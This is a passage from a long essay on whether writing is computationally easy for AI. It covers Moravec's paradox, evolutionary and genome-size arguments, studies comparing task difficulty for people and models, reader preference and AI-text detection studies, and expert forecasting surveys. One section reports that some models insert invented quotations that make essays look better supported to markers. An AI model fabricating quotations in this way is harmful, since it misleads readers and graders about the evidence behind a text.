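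His explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these tasks. They don't seem impressive because everyone can do them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is still bad at it. In the 1988 book, Moravec concluded that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems so when people do it. On this account, how hard a task feels depends on how well the brain suits it.

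Speech is much younger than vision, and writing is much younger than speech. Writing is about 5,000 years old, which is 200 generations at 25 years each, and in most of those generations few people could write. Evolution has had almost no opportunity to adapt the brain to it. If Moravec is right, writing should feel harder than talking, as it does, but the work it adds to talking should take little computation. That would support Wolfram's conclusion but contradict his description of essays as something people readily do.

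However, an essay also needs the older skills. Its writer has to know the language and a good deal about the everyday world. Moravec grouped common sense with perception as things computers did a million times worse than people, and he gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Someone who applied his reasoning to essays in 1991 could have concluded that they would be easy for computers because formal argument is new, or that they would be hard because they also require common sense, which is old.

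### Optimisation pressure, data and spread

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important, but that a skill's age alone doesn't determine how well evolution has optimised it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil argues that being good at communicating gives an animal little advantage if the others are bad at it, so evolution put little pressure on the skill until human culture developed. Evolution heavily optimises a skill only if the skill is old and better performance has made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Even then, progress is slow. In the laboratory, antibiotic-resistant bacteria can take hundreds of generations to outnumber the rest.

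Data matters too, because a machine with a worse learning method can compensate by training on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. By Erdil's reasoning, it isn't surprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots, since language is fairly new in evolutionary terms and text is plentiful. This reasoning applies even better to writing than to speech, because writing is newer and chatbots are trained on text.

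Nobody can measure how much pressure evolution put on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. If the pressure was strong, most people should be close to the best. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as other people's, but a mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as a colleague. Erdil argues that controlling our muscles is harder than language and that language is harder than chess, but that people rank them in the reverse order because they judge difficulty by how far the typical person falls short of the best.

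*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies similar reasoning to jobs in the United States. Two of its four factors are variation between people and the availability of data. A third is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, and so can't easily teach to a machine.

By Erdil's test, the wide spread in how well students write suggests that evolution did little to optimise writing. But the test only works for people with the same amount of training, and twelfth-graders have read and written very different amounts outside school. Practice can account for large differences in skill. Kellogg cites a study in which the best violinists had practised alone for over 10,000 hours and amateurs for 1,500.

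The test also depends on how one measures the spread. One commenter on Erdil's essay objected that Olympic gymnasts are far better than ordinary people at moving their bodies. Another replied that evolution didn't select for gymnastics, and that walking and running are better examples. The gap there is small, because a person can walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take. A typical chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a champion would still lose. But this argument measures running by a ratio of times and chess by the chance of winning. By the chance of winning, the gap in running is large too, since the walker would lose every race.

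The first commenter also argued that walking and talking seem easy only because nobody remembers learning them. The commenter is right about the effort, since small children practise both for much of the day. But the argument doesn't explain why nearly all children learn to walk and talk with an ordinary upbringing, while many people still write poorly after more than ten years of school.

### What a genome can hold

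People learn to write from far fewer words than language models do. Erdil's *genome information bottleneck* argument is that literal "pretraining" by evolution can't explain this, because the genome is too small.

Erdil estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each one in 8 bits would take 100 terabytes. He puts the size of the human genome at 400 megabytes. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to store, so the uncompressed size is closer to 750 megabytes. By either figure, the brain's connections would take over 100,000 times as much storage as the genome. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and humans share a significant portion of it with plants.

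The genome therefore can't specify the strength of each connection. Erdil concludes that it can set only general features, such as the brain's layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that each brain learns the rest during its lifetime. Evolution would then correspond to the engineers who design a network and choose how to train it, and childhood would correspond to pretraining.

The amount of text supports this conclusion. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter, the 180 billion words of distinct text in GPT-3's training data contain roughly 135 gigabytes of information, about 180 times as much as the whole human genome can hold. This is only a rough comparison, because a learner doesn't have to remember every detail. But evolution can't have given children anything like a stored copy of a model's training text.

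The argument limits how much information people inherit, not how much work it took to find that information. A cipher key is short but may be infeasible to find. A few megabytes of very good learning rules could likewise have taken an enormous evolutionary search to find.

A short set of instructions can also influence many connections. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Built-in expectations about grammar might need little space in the genome, so the size argument doesn't settle whether children have them. Writing is a simpler case because it is too recent for evolution to have shaped it much. Any genetic help must come almost entirely from abilities that evolved for other purposes.

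### Whether there is a paradox at all

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. To test it, someone would have to take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the two are negatively related. He argues that the paradox seems true only because AI researchers discuss an unrepresentative set of tasks:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
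| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, or hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so among them human difficulty and AI difficulty are negatively related by definition, whatever the relationship is across all tasks. This is a strong objection to Moravec's paradox as a general law. But it also applies to Narayanan's proposed test, because there is no natural list of all tasks to sample from. Adding a thousand trivial tasks to the list could make the relationship positive.

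Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed in messier ones. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Moravec agreed that reasoning relies on older abilities, but Narayanan goes further and suggests that "abstract" reasoning may not exist as a separate skill.

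Computer vision is another of his counterexamples. It was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when performance improved sharply. The main ideas had existed since the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to use fast graphics processors for AI. This shows that machines can become good at an ancient skill, but it doesn't refute Moravec's claim that seeing takes a lot of computation, because vision improved once researchers had much more computing power.

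Narayanan suggests that feedback may matter more than evolution. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which are good. Essays seem to have the same problem, but models can write passable ones because pretraining provides a different kind of feedback, which teaches them to write like existing texts. It is less clear how pretraining would teach a model to produce better writing than those texts, so the lack of a reliable judge may matter more for expert prose.

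### Direct comparisons of difficulty

Several recent studies compare how hard particular tasks are for people and machines, though none covers anything like a representative sample. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to make volunteers exert effort. The models received each task as an image and attempted it 20 times.

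| Task | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that addition, which economists consider mentally demanding, was the easiest task for the models, while counting zeros was among the hardest. But the models did worst at Sudoku, which also takes people effort, so the results only partly fit Moravec's paradox. The researchers also didn't test any people. These results are averages, and the models varied widely, with the best ones scoring 85% on both counting zeros and Sudoku. A model had at most 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer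 together, so some of the failures may reflect the limit rather than the task.

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people on seven kinds of confusing sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The correct answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is no, because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. People averaged only 28.3% correct. Guessing would average 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the sentences must have misled many readers.

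GPT-5 scored 65.6% with little reasoning and 88.9% with more. However, the people saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, while the models were given the whole sentence at once. With little reasoning, GPT-5 scored 93.7% on sentences that mainly strain memory or logic, but only 46.8% on those that, like the one about the deer, first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. The more parameters a model had, the more closely its order of difficulty for the seven kinds of sentence tended to match people's, with a correlation of up to 0.93. This is evidence against a general reversal of difficulty, though the researchers tested only seven kinds and chose them because people find them hard.

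In tests of other abilities, too, how hard a task is for people only partly predicts how hard it is for AI models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave models long computer tasks and estimated how long each would take a person. Of the tasks estimated at more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models, but only 11.1% of those estimated at under half an hour were easy for them. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children and image-processing models on six cognitive tasks, and what was hard for one group tended to be hard for the other. The match was closer for better models, though they were unusually good at vocabulary and very poor at mentally rotating objects. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of understanding other people's minds, models mostly did well where human experts agreed on the answers. But on the perception questions, the models averaged below 30% even though the experts always agreed.

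Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They gave people and three recent models 100 puzzles, 20 each of five kinds. They measured difficulty for people by the time they took to find a correct answer, and for models by the number of reasoning tokens they used. Within each kind, puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, those that took people longer tended to take the models fewer tokens, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.32.

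The reversal came mostly from two kinds of puzzle. Making 24 out of four numbers was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for the models. Finding the shortest path through a maze was the hardest for the models but easier than average for people. Larger mazes take more work for both, but people, unlike language models, can see a whole maze at a glance.

Moravec's paradox may therefore apply between different kinds of task but not within one kind. If writing works like the puzzles, the ease with which models write school essays is little evidence of how well they will do at plumbing. It is also no reason to think they will easily write a good book, which is much harder for people than a school essay. Nobody has run this kind of test on writing, and it would be difficult because an essay has no correct answer to show when the writer has finished.

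### What earlier writers have already done

Moravec distinguished biological heredity from cultural heredity, which people pass on through example, language, books and now machines. A language model inherits nothing biologically, though engineers choose its design. Its training text, however, is a large part of what people have passed on culturally.

People had to invent the alphabet, the paragraph and the practice of answering objections. Others worked out what there is to say about the causes of the First World War and how to say it so that readers could follow. A model that learns from their texts gets the results without repeating the work, much as a transformer trained on a chess engine's evaluations can play well without searching. The compute used to train the model therefore doesn't reflect the full difficulty of writing an essay, because earlier writers had already done part of the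 work.

Futrell and Hahn suggest that generations of speakers shaped language to suit their limited capacity for prediction. If so, language itself may have become easier, and this could happen much faster than evolution could change the brain. Neither Moravec's explanation nor Erdil's includes this possibility. The change would also help a machine, to the extent that what is predictable for people is predictable for a transformer.

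People benefit from this inheritance too, since a child doesn't have to invent the essay either. Kellogg describes written text as an external memory that supports the thinking of a literate culture. Cultural inheritance therefore doesn't explain why a person needs years of lessons or why a model needs so many more words. But it does mean that the success of language models shows only that essays are fairly easy for a learner with a vast collection of essays to learn from, not how hard it would be to invent essay writing in a world that had only speech.

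The inheritance also helps with some writing much more than other writing. A student essay on the First World War can consist almost entirely of conclusions that historians have already reached. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, they could draw on everything mathematicians had published, but that didn't include the proof they needed.

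## How readers judge model writing against human writing

Wolfram's argument starts from the observation that language models can write passable essays, so it matters how good their writing is. When people mark short essays, models do at least as well as students. In passages of a few hundred words, general readers often prefer a model's prose to a trained writer's. Readers with literary training mostly don't, unless someone has fine-tuned the model on the right books. Models do less well in the few tests of longer works.

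### Marks for essays

Most recent studies of readers use fiction, but a few compare essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a paper about automatic marking, reports that human markers gave students' essays an average of 66.2 and AI models' essays 66.4, a difference that could easily be chance. The models did much worse at programming, where markers gave their programs an average of 40.7 out of 70 and the students' programs 64.3. This fits the view that essays were one of the easier tasks for the models, though equal averages don't show that a model can match the best students.

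*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) found a much larger difference in Korean argumentative essays. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six essays by school pupils and 24 by four models, including GPT-4o. The models averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the pupils 53.44. Spelling and a suitable tone accounted for 45% of the gap, and all three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The pupils did best on natural phrasing and creative content, but the readers agreed poorly on both.

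The models' lead shrank from 25 points over the youngest pupils, in elementary school, to 9 over the oldest, in high school, though the study had essays from only two pupils at each level. The marking also wasn't fully blind. The readers had helped write the marking scheme after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they recorded a guess about each essay's author as they scored it. Their scheme gave half the points to expression, which gets less than a quarter in the official Korean framework. Much of the models' lead therefore comes from skills that children take years to acquire and that a model almost inevitably learns from its training text.

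In Estonia, GPT-4.1's essays scored even higher, but the grader was apparently another model. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 essays got the full 27 points. The AI grader also gave students' essays 18.2 on average, while human graders gave them 13.95, so full marks from a model are weak evidence of what a teacher would give. Models don't necessarily favour writing by models, though, since the AI markers in the physics study gave AI-written essays lower marks than students' essays.

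Markers can also miss factual errors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models to explain how they recognised each company's writing, and the models associated Google's Gemini models with clichés and invented quotations. An invented quotation makes an essay seem better supported to a marker who doesn't look it up. The average marks above don't show how often that happened.

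### Passages in the style of well-known authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set a much higher standard than the school essay. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing from a leading American programme. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Both groups received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

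Readers then compared a human passage with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate test, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. One group of readers was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the other was 516 people with college degrees. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had imitated.

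The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage.

| Readers | Prompted model, quality | Prompted model, style | Fine-tuned model, quality | Fine-tuned model, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The paper gives percentages for the fine-tuned models and odds ratios for the prompted ones, which makes the preference in the prompted case look larger. For trained readers' judgments of quality, the odds ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for the human text. But this ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the model's passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. Because there are only two passages to choose from, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so trained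 readers picked the model's passage about 36 times for every 100 times they picked the human one, or 27% of the time. The paper's percentages for the fine-tuned models match its odds ratios under the same conversion.

Of the results favoring AI, the trained readers' 58% for the fine-tuned models is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. General readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' passages, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their 57% therefore reflects a slight average preference among people with very different tastes. The paper also cites a New York Times quiz with a similarly small margin, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages.

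Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before the AI was fine-tuned and the AI's text in 62% afterwards. This is evidently the same experiment with the same 28 writers, so it isn't independent confirmation. The higher figure is probably a count of majority verdicts, since three trained readers judged each pair and 124 of the 150 pairs is 82.7%. The paper adds that general readers mostly praised flow and clarity when explaining their choices, while the writers discussed narrative voice and the characters' inner lives.

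Fine-tuning apparently helped by removing the models' habits, especially clichés. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning cost a median of 81 dollars per author, which buys about 3 million tokens of training at the price given in the paper. Training on authors with more books didn't give noticeably better results. So GPT-4o already had most of the ability it needed to write such passages, and a tiny amount of further training was enough to elicit it, as with the school arithmetic that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested.

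This result goes well beyond Wolfram's "passable", but it covers only a narrow part of expert writing. The instructions already specified the events and characters in each passage. The passages were 450 words long, so none could fail because of something written 200 pages earlier. The human writers were also imitating another author's voice, and they might do better in their own. They had no time limit and earned 75 dollars per passage, but they had seen 20 samples of that author's work, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on all of it. The result for fine-tuning comes from only 30 AI passages, all by GPT-4o.

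### Complete short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested whole stories in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). Each participant read one of six short stories. Three came from a respected literary magazine or collection, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader, often falsely, that the author was a person or that it was ChatGPT.

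According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), 1,682 readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. They also gave a story higher ratings when they believed a person had written it. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a podcast episode from 2 December, discusses the same study.

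Having many readers makes the ratings of these six stories precise, but it can't show that other stories would get similar ratings. With only three stories on each side, a single story that most readers found dull could produce much of the difference.

An experiment with many more stories had a different result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories from ChatGPT and 100 students, then gave 380 people one story each. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but ChatGPT's stories drew them less into the world of the story, which the researchers attribute to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns. The students did better against ChatGPT than the published authors in the Villanova study did, which is surprising because the students weren't professional writers. ChatGPT may have improved between the two experiments, or the three published stories may have been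 unusually demanding.

Other results from the past few years mostly favour the models or show a near tie. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as people's, and reports a similar penalty when stories are labelled as AI-written. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers preferred the AI's.

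All of these tests judge quality by how much readers like a text. Weisberg says in TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* that AI texts tend to be clearer and easier to process, while the human stories were subtler. ChatGPT usually stated the main message outright instead of letting readers infer it from what the characters said and did. Someone who reads a story once for an online survey will probably reward that, and can't give a story credit for improving on a second reading. Stating the message outright can be a weakness in fiction, but it can earn marks in a school essay, where the teacher has asked for a clear main point.

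### Telling the two apart

Most people can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, including six in which 4,600 participants judged texts that introduced their supposed authors. They were right 50 to 52% of the time. In an experiment with poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

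Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 people one human story and one by ChatGPT and asked which was which. In the first group, 40% of 424 people got it right, and in the second, 52% of 481. The first group did worse than chance, though the researchers describe the results only as no better than chance. If all 424 had guessed at random, they would almost never have scored so low, so many of them must have noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

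Practice with language models makes readers much better at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed people nonfiction articles of under a thousand words. Four people who had little experience of using models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. The majority vote of five frequent users was right for 299 of 300 articles. These users noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Even so, one of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human. In the Villanova study, too, people guessed better if they said they knew AI well, but not if they said they knew fiction well. The skill seems to be familiarity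 with how models write rather than literary judgment.

Those habits persist in newer models. Desai and colleagues tested models as detectors, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, identified 97% of entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. The researchers also separated a text's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its wording. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, while other leading models did so in only 30 to 80%. This suggests that AI-generated text differs from human text in its ideas as well as its wording.

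Whether a text is recognisable is a separate question from whether it is good. Many readers could recognise a page of Hemingway, for example. Nor does a text have to be good to pass as human, since a dull human essay would pass too. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that in 2026 online readers accused three of the five winning entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI-generated. Desai and colleagues note that the author of one accused story was cleared of misconduct and later won the overall prize.

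### Sameness, difficulty and length

Readers who see only one story each can't notice that a model keeps writing the same one. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) took 10,272 short stories from published books and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write their own versions from the same premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the five writers, then described each story by 304 features, such as how often it jumps around in time.

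Even without stylistic features, a classifier separated human stories from AI ones, scoring 93.2% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. The human stories had more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices, and they varied more. Some of that extra variety is unsurprising, because many people wrote the human stories and editors had selected them, while only five models wrote the AI ones.

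*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, in which researchers generated 11,800 stories with one model and one prompt. In nearly all of them, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by returning to tradition and organising community events. More varied prompts would surely have produced more varied stories, but the result still fits the theorems about generating a language, in which a generator needn't cover the language's full range. It is easier to have one reliable way to write a passable story than to be able to write the many different stories people write.

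The same paper says that long fiction remains difficult for models. In experiments with plays, its author's laboratory got usable dialogue and character development for a page or two. The laboratory has since begun to study complete AI-generated novels. Its first findings are that the same model writes very different fiction depending on the prompts and how people organise the work, which makes it hard to separate what a model can do alone at this length from what it can do with a person directing it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also say that models can't yet keep plot, theme and quality consistent over thousands of words without help, though they think models eventually will. This limitation would fit the experiments on planning inside models, which found little sign of detailed plans for long stretches of text.

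Sales are even weaker evidence. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies. Those books may have been worse, but sales also depend on advertising and how well known the author is.

The writing of some recent models may also be harder to read than the story experiments suggest. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, such as long strings of nouns. All nine of the more advanced models they studied used rare word combinations more often than people do. These models also more often used lifeless things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation that is "eating its own tail".

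The effects were smaller in essays than in chat and programming, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. No readers took part, so the study can't show that anyone understood less. The researchers suspect the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards a correct answer whether or not a person can follow it. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to describe events and penalised long descriptions. It learned to leave out optional words such as "that", even in some constructions it hadn't practised.

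### Having something to say to someone

Clark and colleagues contrast this kind of training with the history of human languages, which developed among people who needed others to understand them. *Is Writing Computationally Easy?* raises a related objection, that a language model isn't trying to convince anyone of anything. The reader studies can't address this objection because they compare the texts, not how they were produced.

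The strongest example for the objection is a letter of recommendation. Suppose a teacher writes "She asked better questions than anyone else I have taught", and a model that knows only the student's name produces the same sentence. Even if the sentence is true, an admissions officer learns about the student only from the teacher's version, because the teacher has known hundreds of students and would lose credibility by lying. If the task is to tell a reader what the writer has found out, the model hasn't done it, however good the letter looks.

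Many essays resemble the letter to some degree. People take a historian's judgment seriously partly because the historian has read the archives and will have to defend the conclusion. On this view, writing includes the months in the archive, and the success of language models shows only that the last step is easy. The imitation experiment fits this view well, since the researchers supplied the content of every passage, so neither the people nor the models had to find anything to say.

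Many writers seem to hold this view, at least after learning that they have sometimes preferred an AI's text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their participants who had learned this. Many lost confidence in their own taste and began to define writing by its process and intention rather than the quality of the result. In Arab48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026), Weisberg says that people write to express themselves and make sense of their experiences. In the same article, Luke Kennard, a professor of creative writing at the University of Birmingham, says he thinks the main question is whether there is any point in using models to write, not whether they can produce coherent text.

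One can reply that a task can be defined by its product. A calculator adds without any interest in the sum. Complexity theorists define a problem by which outputs are correct for each input, regardless of what produces them. If a teacher would give a model's text a good mark, the model has produced what was assigned, and we can ask how much computation that took, which is the question Wolfram's claim answers.

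The objection that an essay requires a writer with something to communicate would also rule out many school essays. A 15-year-old writing about the causes of the First World War usually has nothing to say that the teacher doesn't already know, and may not want to tell anyone about them.

The experiments with labels show that readers care who wrote a story. They rate it higher when they believe a person wrote it, and Weisberg thinks this is because they value authenticity. But the words were the same under both labels, so the label can't have changed how hard they were to produce.

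If we define the task by its product, we still have to choose which product to measure. Communication has results too, such as whether readers understood the argument and whether what they came to believe is true. Researchers could measure these instead of asking which text readers like, and such a test would penalise an invented quotation or a letter about a student the writer has never met. Much of the objection is therefore a good argument for better tests, which a model could pass or fail just as a human writer could.

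The rest of the objection applies to texts that depend on who wrote them, such as an apology or a memoir. A model's story about a childhood can't be a memoir, however good its prose, but this has nothing to do with how much computation a memoir takes. It hardly matters who wrote a mathematical proof, because anyone with the training can check it, yet finding a proof can take far more computation than writing an apology.

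## How forecasts based on task difficulty have fared

If people can judge how hard a task is for a machine, they should also be able to predict roughly when a machine will do it. Forecasters have tried this for essays, novels, mathematics, manual work and general intelligence. They have predicted the order in which machines would do tasks better than the dates, because dates also depend on how fast AI improves, but they have sometimes got the order wrong too.

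### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when various tasks will become feasible for AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, but each researcher estimated only four, so each task received about 250 answers.

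Two of the tasks involve writing. One is writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector. The other is writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers expected AI to manage the essay by 2026 and the bestseller by 2049.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year or so models could write school essays that would get good marks. The researchers had expected this to take ten years, and it took six or seven. Their forecast was fairly good, especially since they made it a year before the transformer was published.

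The date for the bestseller moved much more. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to write one before 2030, about 20 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. It is hard to tell whether a model can already do this, because a book may reach the list on its author's fame, and an author who let a model write it would have good reason to hide that. Models probably can't yet, since they still seem to need a person's direction to write long fiction, but the 2016 survey's date of 2049 now looks far too late.

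Novels didn't become easier to write between 2016 and 2023. Researchers predicted earlier dates in 2023 for most of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This suggests they had changed their minds about the pace of AI, probably because of ChatGPT, and not about novels in particular.

Researchers in these surveys also estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though the answers date from December 2024.

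When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, researchers gave much later dates, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round. These answers contradict the ones about tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet researchers put the occupations 56 years later. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If rewording a question can move the answer by half a century, the date for any single task deserves little trust.

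The sample may also be biased, though it isn't clear in which direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people optimistic about AI's potential. But Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied.

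### Mathematics and irreducible processes

Wolfram argued that neural networks could write essays because essays are computationally shallow. He expected the networks to remain weak at mathematics and exact computation unless they could use ordinary programs for that work.

Results on FrontierMath seem to contradict him. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to be research-level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

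The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost points for correct answers because of these errors. But that can't account for a rise of more than 90 percentage points, so anyone who expected networks to stay weak at this kind of mathematics was wrong.

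FrontierMath results do not show whether networks can do irreducible computation. The problems are hard for people, but the mathematicians who wrote them knew the answers, often because they had found a clever way to avoid a long calculation. The test therefore favours problems that have shortcuts. Epoch has also let models run programs during the test, so they could leave some of the calculation to an ordinary computer, as Wolfram recommended.

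Proving theorems is closer to pure reasoning, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result suggests that models can now do it at a high level. Finding proofs isn't easy in general, since no method can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. But mathematicians work on questions that resemble earlier ones, and the published proofs contain many techniques that a network can learn and combine. Proofs are also easy to check, so developers can train a model on many of its own attempts.

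This success is consistent with Wolfram's theory that networks do well where there are regularities to learn, but the theory doesn't identify which tasks have them. If mathematics has more regularities than he thought, he overestimated its difficulty, just as he says other people overestimated the difficulty of writing essays.

He also described networks mostly in terms of a single forward pass, but the models that now do well at mathematics write out long chains of thought.

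Simulating a cellular automaton is a better test of irreducibility. In Wolfram's experiment, a small network got the complicated stretches only vaguely right. A large language model could avoid that problem by writing out every row. With 64 cells per row, 1,000 rows contain 64,000 cells. If the model got one cell in 10,000 wrong on average, it would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing without an error. At one in a million, the chance would be about 94%.

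Even a model that produced a perfect simulation would still have carried out every step, so the result wouldn't mean it had found a shortcut. The simulation would also be very inefficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 98 billion FLOPs per token, so at one token per cell, it would use that many to compute a cell that an ordinary program looks up in a table of eight entries. A model with access to a computer would do better to write that program, which takes a few lines, but then the computer would carry out the steps and the result would show only that the model can program.

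Wolfram's expectation about mathematics failed because he misjudged what kind of task it is. His expectation about irreducible processes hasn't failed, and it shouldn't be judged by scores on mathematics tests.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Another way to measure difficulty is to time people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering and related fields, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

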